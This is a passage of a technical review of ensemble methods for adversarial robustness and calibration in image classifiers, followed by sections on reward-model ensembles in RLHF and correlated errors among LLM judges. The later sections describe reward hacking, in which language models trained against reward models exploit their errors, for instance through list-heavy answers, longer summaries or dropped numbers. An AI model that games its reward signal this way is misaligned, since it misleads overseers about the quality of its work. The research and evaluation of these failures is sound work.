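Here α is a step size, and confᵣ and accᵣ are the mean confidence and accuracy on held-out images that are about as easy to attack. If the network is overconfident about a group, the labels for that group become softer.

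Label adaptation can be combined with an ensemble in two ways. Adapting the labels separately for each of five members gave a calibration error of 5.5% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 5.1% on corrupted ImageNet images, compared with 6.5% and 4.2% for an ordinary ensemble. Adapting them to the averaged prediction gave lower errors of 4.4% and 4.0%, probably because it corrects for the drop in confidence that averaging causes.

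These figures all come from unattacked images. Softer labels don't limit how far a perturbation can move the confidence, so the method reduces ordinary overconfidence but doesn't defend against attacks.

### Training the members to differ

Attacks often transfer between an ensemble's members, so several groups have tried to make the members less alike. Penalising agreement about the right class would cost accuracy. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, therefore penalise agreement about the wrong classes only. They train all the members together with the loss

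loss = Σₘ cross-entropyₘ − α H(p̄) − β log det G

Each member of the ensemble gets a vector, made by removing the right class from its probabilities and rescaling the rest to length one. The matrix G contains the inner products of these vectors. Its determinant is 1 if the vectors are all at right angles and 0 if two of them are the same. Because probabilities are never negative, two vectors can be at right angles only if the members put their leftover probability on completely different classes. With ten classes and three members, each member could have three of the nine wrong classes to itself. If an attack then pushed one member towards "cat", one of its three classes, the other two members would start with almost no probability on "cat".

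The term H(p̄) is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Pang and colleagues prove that without this term, the penalty has no effect, because the best solution is for every member to be certain of the right class. The method therefore also rewards low confidence on ordinary images. An ensemble trained this way could look less overconfident even if its members were just as easy to attack together.

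Pang and colleagues report better robustness against several standard attacks, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. However, the penalty only affects predictions on the training images, and an attacker looks for images outside that set. In *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries*, Bogun, Kostadinov and Borth (2022) also object that members can differ in their predictions for the wrong classes and still depend on the same parts of the image. They instead penalise similarity between the members' gradients, which show how each pixel affects the probability of the right class. They report the best results from combining this penalty with DVERGE, which trains each member on adversarial images computed from the other members.

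Differences between members' gradients make an attack harder but do not necessarily stop it. Suppose that five members have gradients of equal length at right angles to each other. A step against the sum of these gradients lowers every member's probability for the right class, at 1/√5, or 45%, of the rate possible against one member alone. To a first approximation, the attacker needs a perturbation 2.2 times as large to have the same effect on all five members.

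The evidence from stronger attacks is discouraging for ensembles in general. *CARE* (2024) cites earlier work in which attackers who adapted to an ensemble easily defeated it, and describes it as unclear whether ensembles improve robustness at all. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) tested ensembles whose members each learned from differently transformed images. When the transformations were reversible, such as flips and rotations, an iterated attack on one member also fooled another about 60% of the time and reduced the whole ensemble's accuracy to an average of 33%.

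With irreversible transformations, such as added noise or compression, accuracy under attack was around 50%, and adding ensemble members made little difference. That figure may be too high because Liao and colleagues relied on transferred attacks. They could not easily carry a perturbation back through these transformations to the original image.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) is the most prominent recent attempt to get robustness from an ensemble. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's starting point was that an attack on a network's final answer only partly corrupts the features in its earlier layers. If a perturbation makes a network label a dog as a car, the features in its middle layers still look mostly like those of a dog. They therefore built an ensemble inside a single network by attaching a small classifier to each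 of several layers.

The network receives each picture at four resolutions at once, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. A rule called CrossMax then combines the layers' scores:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores, so that no layer dominates.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it, so that no class wins through one extreme score.
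3. Use the third-highest remaining score for each class as the final score.

An attacker who fools one or two layers should therefore gain little. Without adversarial training, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack perturbations of up to 8/255. They also used the rule to combine ten separate ResNet-18s, taking the median in the last step. At 6/255, this was 17 times as accurate on CIFAR-10 as ordinary averaging.

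In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the single-network version with the released code and attacked it again. The table shows its accuracy on 100 test images as they strengthened the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| 500-step gradient attack | 54.0% | 34.6% |
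| Same, computed with a plain mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two separately developed attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The sampling error on 100 images is about six percentage points either way, far too small for the original claim to hold. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from computing the perturbation with a mean in place of CrossMax, then applying it to the real defence. CrossMax had been masking the gradients, probably because its last step takes each class's score from one layer, and that layer keeps changing as the image changes.

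AutoAttack alone was therefore not enough, and a simple check would have revealed this. Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack code, which found one only 60% of the time. Anyone testing an ensemble that combines its members in an unusual way can run the same check.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also pointed out that attacks on their network produced recognisable changes, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". Attacks on robust networks often do this, but their network was not robust.

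The first version of the re-evaluation contained an error too. Its attack ran in stages and measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's result instead of the original image, so the total perturbation could reach ten times the allowed budget. Fort found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

### Adversarial training

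Zhang and colleagues say that empirical defences of this kind have all been broken, except those based on adversarial training. Adversarial training chooses the weights θ to solve

min over θ of the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximization attacks the current network, usually with projected gradient descent. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image. These two steps alternate throughout training, so it takes several times more computation than ordinary training.

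The original recipe for deep ensembles included a weak form of this as an optional step. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues moved each pixel of a training image by 1% of its range in a single step, then minimised the sum of the losses on the original and altered images. On handwritten digits, this improved accuracy, negative log-likelihood and Brier score at every ensemble size, and worked better than random changes. On house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. They concluded that it was not always necessary.

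Full adversarial training appears to protect uncertainty as well as predictions. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) tested 15 CIFAR-10 and 8 ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. They used the stabilising attack to induce overconfidence, and induced underconfidence by pushing each prediction towards an even spread across the classes. Both attacks ran for 150 steps, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

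They also offer a theoretical reason. Take a two-class problem in which the right probability for an image is z, and suppose that an attack can shift the network's output by β. In their analysis, ordinary training leads to an output of z, but adversarial training leads to

z − β(2z − 1)

If z is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the output is 0.82. Adversarial training therefore makes a network underconfident, so an attacker must raise its confidence further to make it overconfident. The derivation assumes unlimited data and a stable balance between attack and defence, so it gives the direction of the effect but not a reliable estimate of its size.

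The results mostly agree with it. The table averages the networks' signed calibration errors, which are roughly mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Networks | No attack | Overconfidence attack | Underconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all 15 | −19 | −9 | −28 |
| ImageNet, four ResNets | −6 | +19 | −18 |
| ImageNet, four newer architectures | −17 | −3 | −27 |

The overconfidence attack made only five of the CIFAR-10 networks overconfident, and none by more than 6 points. It had a much larger effect on the four ImageNet ResNets, which were better calibrated before the attack.

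Much of this protection thus comes from the networks being underconfident before any attack. Ledda and colleagues rank the networks by how far the two attacks can move the entropy of their predictions. The second-ranked network, a ResNet-18, had confidence about 39 points below its accuracy on ordinary images. (They consider the first-ranked network's result unreliable because its gradients may be masked.) A network that gave the same probabilities for every input would rank first. The comparison also includes no undefended network, so it cannot show how much adversarial training helped.

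The protection is weaker on unfamiliar inputs, and partial at best. For six of the CIFAR-10 networks, Ledda and colleagues mixed ordinary test images with CIFAR-100 images of unfamiliar classes and used entropy to tell them apart. Without an attack, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.84. After an overconfidence attack on the unfamiliar images, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five networks and to 0.35 for the sixth.

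*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of training using four attacks that change the confidence without changing the predicted class. The table gives the calibration error before and after the most damaging attack.

| Data and budget | Training | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 3.1% | 18.8% |
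| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Standard | 3.7% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Adversarial | 9.0% | 13.5% |

On ImageNet, adversarial training clearly helped. On CIFAR-10, it made the calibration error more stable but also higher, so the standard network was better calibrated even under attack. One attack on the adversarially trained ImageNet network cut its calibration error from 9.0% to 0.9% by raising confidence in the predicted class, as expected if the network was underconfident.

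Attacks that lower confidence further are the greater danger for these networks. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) show a small perturbation reducing an ordinary ResNet-50's confidence that a photograph showed a Samoyed from 40.1% to 2.3%, although Samoyed was still its top class. They propose adding such images to the training data, but the preprint's comparison tables are still blank, so this is only a suggestion for now.

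None of these tests used ensembles of adversarially trained networks. Such an ensemble could inherit the members' underconfidence, and averaging would then add to it.

### Training for low confidence under attack

Adversarial training trains a network to answer correctly and confidently for any perturbation within a set budget. It doesn't constrain the network's answers outside that budget, and attackers often succeed with a slightly larger perturbation or one of a different kind. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) instead trains the network to become less confident as an attack moves an image further from the original, so that a confidence threshold can reject the altered image.

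During training, the attack looks for the perturbation δ that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class. With K classes, the training label for the attacked image is then

λ × (1 for the right class, 0 for the others) + (1 − λ) × (1/K for every class)

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))^ρ

Here ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel, and ρ sets how quickly the target confidence falls as ‖δ‖ grows. With ρ = 10 and ten classes, the target for the right class is 1 for an unchanged image, 0.41 at a tenth of the budget, and almost exactly 0.1 at half the budget. Half of each batch consists of ordinary images, which keep their normal labels.

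Stutz and colleagues use a simple case to show why this can preserve accuracy. Suppose two images with different labels are exactly ε apart, and one makes up 30% of the data. Standard adversarial training trains the model to give two different confident answers at the same point, so its error rate can't fall below 30%. Their method can classify both images correctly, because it trains the model to spread its confidence evenly across the labels at distance ε.

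The unusually thorough evaluation used a threshold that rejected at most 1% of correctly classified ordinary images. For each kind of perturbation, it ran seven attacks that tried to maximise confidence, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and counted the worst result for each image. The reported robustness was better than that of standard adversarial training against kinds of attack not used in training, including larger perturbations, changes to only a few pixels, and noise images optimised to produce high confidence.

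The drawback is that the network rejects attacked images instead of classifying them. This is appropriate if a person can check the rejected images, but an attacker can still cause delays. The method also didn't improve calibration on ordinary images in tests by Qin and colleagues. Compared with ordinary training, its calibration error was about the same on CIFAR-10 (2.4%) and higher on CIFAR-100 (8.0%, up from 6.1%).

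### Certificates

All the results so far depend on the attacks used, and a better attack could overturn them. Certificates do not have this weakness. The usual way to obtain one for a large network is Gaussian smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the same network on each, and combines the predictions. This resembles an ensemble whose members share the same weights but receive different inputs.

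A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the combined prediction only by a limited amount. For each image, one can calculate a radius within which the predicted class cannot change, as well as a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the confidence within a chosen radius R.

Emde and colleagues turn these limits into a bound on the Brier score. The predicted class is fixed, so the attacker's best hope is to minimise confidence in the right answers and maximise it in the wrong ones:

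certified Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ [ rᵢ (1 − lᵢ)² + (1 − rᵢ) uᵢ² ]

where rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that a right answer has a confidence of 0.9 with limits of 0.7 and 0.97, and a wrong one has 0.6 with limits of 0.4 and 0.8. The ordinary Brier score is (0.01 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.185. The certified score is (0.09 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.365, and no perturbation within the radius can make it worse.

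Expected calibration error is harder to bound because of its bins. Suppose the attacker can lower the confidence of a right answer to 0.60 and raise that of a wrong answer to 0.62. If both fall in a bin from 0.6 to 0.7, their errors mostly cancel, and the calibration error is 0.11. If the attacker raises the wrong answer only to 0.59, the two answers fall in different bins, so their errors don't cancel and the calibration error is about 0.50.

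The worst case therefore depends on which bin each prediction falls in. Emde and colleagues define the certified calibration error as the highest value that any perturbations within the radius can produce, and search for it with a numerical solver. The solver finds bad combinations of confidence levels within minutes but may miss the worst one, so they call its result the approximate certified calibration error. It is an estimate, whereas the certified Brier score is a proven bound.

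In their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the certified Brier score roughly doubled at a radius of 0.25 for networks smoothed with little noise. With heavy noise it rose by less than half, but those networks did worse at small radii. The radius is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. A perturbation of length 0.25 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only about one brightness step out of 255. Covering every perturbation within the usual limit of 8/255 per value would require a radius of about 1.74.

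Emde and colleagues then tried to improve the bounds by training against the perturbations that most damage calibration. They started from smoothed CIFAR-10 networks that had already undergone adversarial training. The table compares the networks before and after this calibration training and, for each measure, shows the better of the training's two versions.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Approximate certified calibration error, before → after | Certified Brier score, before → after |
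|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% → 10.0% | 0.087 → 0.081 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% → 27.1% | 0.109 → 0.102 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% → 41.3% | 0.289 → 0.194 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% → 47.1% | 0.363 → 0.249 |

The gains are substantial at large radii, but a possible calibration error of 47% is still far too high to rely on the confidence. The bounds also cover only images whose predicted class the method can certify at a given radius. On ImageNet, the extra training improved results by only 1% to 2%.

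Certification also takes a lot of computation. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and tested only 500 ImageNet pictures. Smoothing works with any classifier, so a tester could apply it to the averaged output of an ensemble, but five members would need 500,000 predictions per image. The additional training adds far less computation, because its attacks take only about 3% longer to compute than those in standard adversarial training for smoothed networks.

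## Testing ensembles of reward models

In the previous tests, someone computed each attack. A reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers, comes under similar pressure without an attacker, because training a language model to produce high-scoring answers amounts to searching for answers that the reward model overrates.

### How training finds overrated answers

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, after people have marked which answer they prefer. If r(a) is the score of answer a, the predicted probability that people prefer a to b is

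P = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Training raises this probability for the answers that people chose. Developers then use the scores in place of human judgement. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and developers keep the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. A penalty usually limits how far its output probabilities move from the starting model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

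A reward model's score is the sum of an answer's quality and an error, so selecting answers with high scores also selects for large errors. Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then has an average score of 2.5, of which 1.25 is error. With 512 answers, the average error in the highest score rises to 2.15.

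Quality still rises with n in this example, but it can fall if unusual answers have larger errors. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a single reward model to choose among a small language model's answers to school maths problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers per problem. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

### Three ways to combine the scores

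Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the members' scores:

- the mean score
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty

In the example below, five members score three answers, and λ is 0.5. The true quality is known only because the example is invented.

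| Answer | Members' scores | True quality | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Off-topic | 5.0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.61 |
| Long and evasive | 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

One member overrates the off-topic answer so badly that the mean ranks it above the correct answer, but the other two rules do not. All five members overrate the evasive answer by a similar amount, so it wins under every rule.

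Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no rule using only these scores can fix this. If an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every member's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be the same. The evasive answer's scores fit a quality of 2.0 with small errors just as well as a quality of −0.5 with every member about 2.5 too high, and telling these apart takes evidence other than the scores.

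The three rules are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula:

combined score = −β log( (1/M) Σₘ exp(−rₘ / β) )

A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance. Hahami and colleagues therefore suggest λ = 1/(2β) as the default weight on the variance, with β set to the weight of the KL penalty.

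With this default, an answer's score can fall below every ensemble member's score. In the example, λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1, and the off-topic answer gets −0.61 with the variance penalty but 0.46 with the exact formula. A KL weight of 0.01, which Coste and colleagues used in some runs, would make λ equal to 50, but they used values of λ such as 0.1 and 0.5. Estimates of the variance from five members also have a typical error of about 71%.

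Testers also have to put the members on a common scale. Adding a constant to all of one member's scores for a prompt changes none of its predicted preferences, but it can change the ensemble's lowest score and variance. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with a small training penalty that pulls the scores of the two responses in each pair towards a sum of zero.

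### A reference score in place of correct labels

Open-ended answers have no correct label, so testers compare the ensemble's score with a trusted reference score. The reference score may come from people, a much larger reward model, or a program that checks answers to maths problems. If the ensemble's score keeps rising during optimisation while the reference score falls, the language model is exploiting the ensemble's errors.

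| Measure for a classifier | Counterpart for a reward-model ensemble |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reference score of the chosen answers, or how often they beat the starting model's answers |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | Ensemble score minus reference score, on a common scale |
| Perturbation budget | Number of answers searched, or KL divergence from the starting model |
| AUROC of disagreement for wrong predictions | AUROC of disagreement for overrated answers |

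Accuracy and calibration on ordinary preference pairs are still worth measuring, but we can learn little from them about what happens under optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of the same size to judge summaries. Their accuracy on held-out pairs was nearly identical, with a mean of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pre-training each picked the best of 64 summaries, they agreed only 26% of the time.

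The reference can be wrong too. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the reference looks exactly like an error that all the members share. They suggest using two references whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact checker and a separate model. Two language models may not be enough, because the two reference models they compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

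### The two main experiments

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the reference and as the source of preference labels for training smaller reward models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members that shared their pre-training and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. In some runs, the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people.

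Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models, tested with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, raised the final reference score by about 30% over single models, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, averaging the members' scores still led to over-optimisation, but using the lowest score or penalising variance did not. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, and better than ensembles of three.

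Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it. With either rule, a KL weight of 0.01 was enough to stop it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final reference score.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using real human preferences. They pre-trained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), then fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare five-member ensembles whose members were pre-trained separately with ones whose members shared pre-training. The table shows how often the answer chosen by ensembles of 3-billion-parameter members beat the starting model's answer, according to a larger reward model.

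| Scoring rule | Summaries, shared pre-training | Summaries, separate | Assistant answers, shared | Assistant answers, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | **90.0%** | 80.5% | **81.6%** |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Lowest score | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

Single reward models reached 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on assistant answers. Pre-training the ensemble's members separately helped under every rule for combining their scores, and taking the mean worked best. Cautious rules may matter more when labels are noisy or the search is long, but Eisenstein and colleagues searched at most 64 answers.

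In reinforcement learning on summaries, the benefit of separate pre-training depended on the size of the reward models. At a KL weight of 0.01 with the mean rule and 770 million parameters per model, the reference score was 1.43 for single models, 1.56 for ensembles with shared pre-training and 2.04 for ensembles with separate pre-training. With 3 billion parameters, both kinds of ensemble scored about 2.4, and single models scored 1.73. With 220 million, even separate pre-training did not prevent over-optimisation. Weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the reference score from −0.34 to −0.82.

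Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors shared by every member of an ensemble, much as different vision models fail on the same photographs. After training against an ensemble, the assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

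The choice of reference probably explains part of the difference between the two papers. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, the reference model also produced the labels, so any response it overrated counted as good. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences as the ensemble members. When they used a general language model as the judge instead, they found more reward hacking.

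### Cheaper ensembles and other penalties

Pre-training five large models to build an ensemble usually costs too much, so most later work shares one model among the members. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten small output layers, or heads, on one frozen model with 2 billion parameters. The ensemble takes 9.34 GB instead of about 90 GB and has 20,480 trainable parameters. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter model performed about as well as three complete reward models. But the heads cannot disagree about anything the shared features leave out, which is also true of image ensembles built on one frozen network.

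Each member can instead have its own low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable additions to the shared model's layers. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared heads, LoRA adapters, dropout and a Bayesian output layer on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The heads formed an anchored ensemble, in which each head's anchor was its own random starting weights. No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Heads and the Bayesian layer did much better when the starting model had already been trained to score answers. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence. It did not test any method in reinforcement learning.

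Yu and colleagues replace disagreement with a measure of how unusual an answer is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract its prediction error from the score. This could catch an error that a whole ensemble shares, provided the answer is unusual. On the maths problems, it raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% when choosing among 512 answers. However, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model's score reached 80.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on that score. On a harder set of reasoning problems, ignoring the score reached 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for combining the two.

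### Whether disagreement still signals error in stronger models

Disagreement between reward models seems to be informative mainly when it is large. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared two 8-billion-parameter reward models against a 70-billion-parameter reference. The correlation between disagreement and answer quality was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on answers from a language model trained to make the two reward models disagree. That training also pushed the second reward model's score down, so part of the correlation may come from how the answers were produced.

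The same method found serious errors in reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, and another to text without punctuation. A second reward model scored these answers low, so an ensemble could have caught the errors. But the method searches only for errors that the second model does not share, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it misses errors that both models make.

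Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models from three families on maths problems, with 32 candidate answers per problem. The ensemble chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single members did, and it overstated quality less. No scoring rule clearly beat the mean. About 37% of the test problems had a correct answer among the candidates, but selecting by the mean found one for only 10%.

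The evidence on the strongest models comes from language models used as judges, which pick the better of two answers instead of giving each a score. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. However many judges there are, this cannot exceed 1/ρ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product labelling, 21 judges were worth about 2.6. Error correlation there was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

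Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that more accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on one benchmark, but their error correlation was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different developers barely helped, since the correlation between frontier models was 0.42 across developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

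Frontier judges shared far fewer errors with smaller open models, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five open models to six frontier ones doubled the number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok was less independent but more accurate, at 93.3%.
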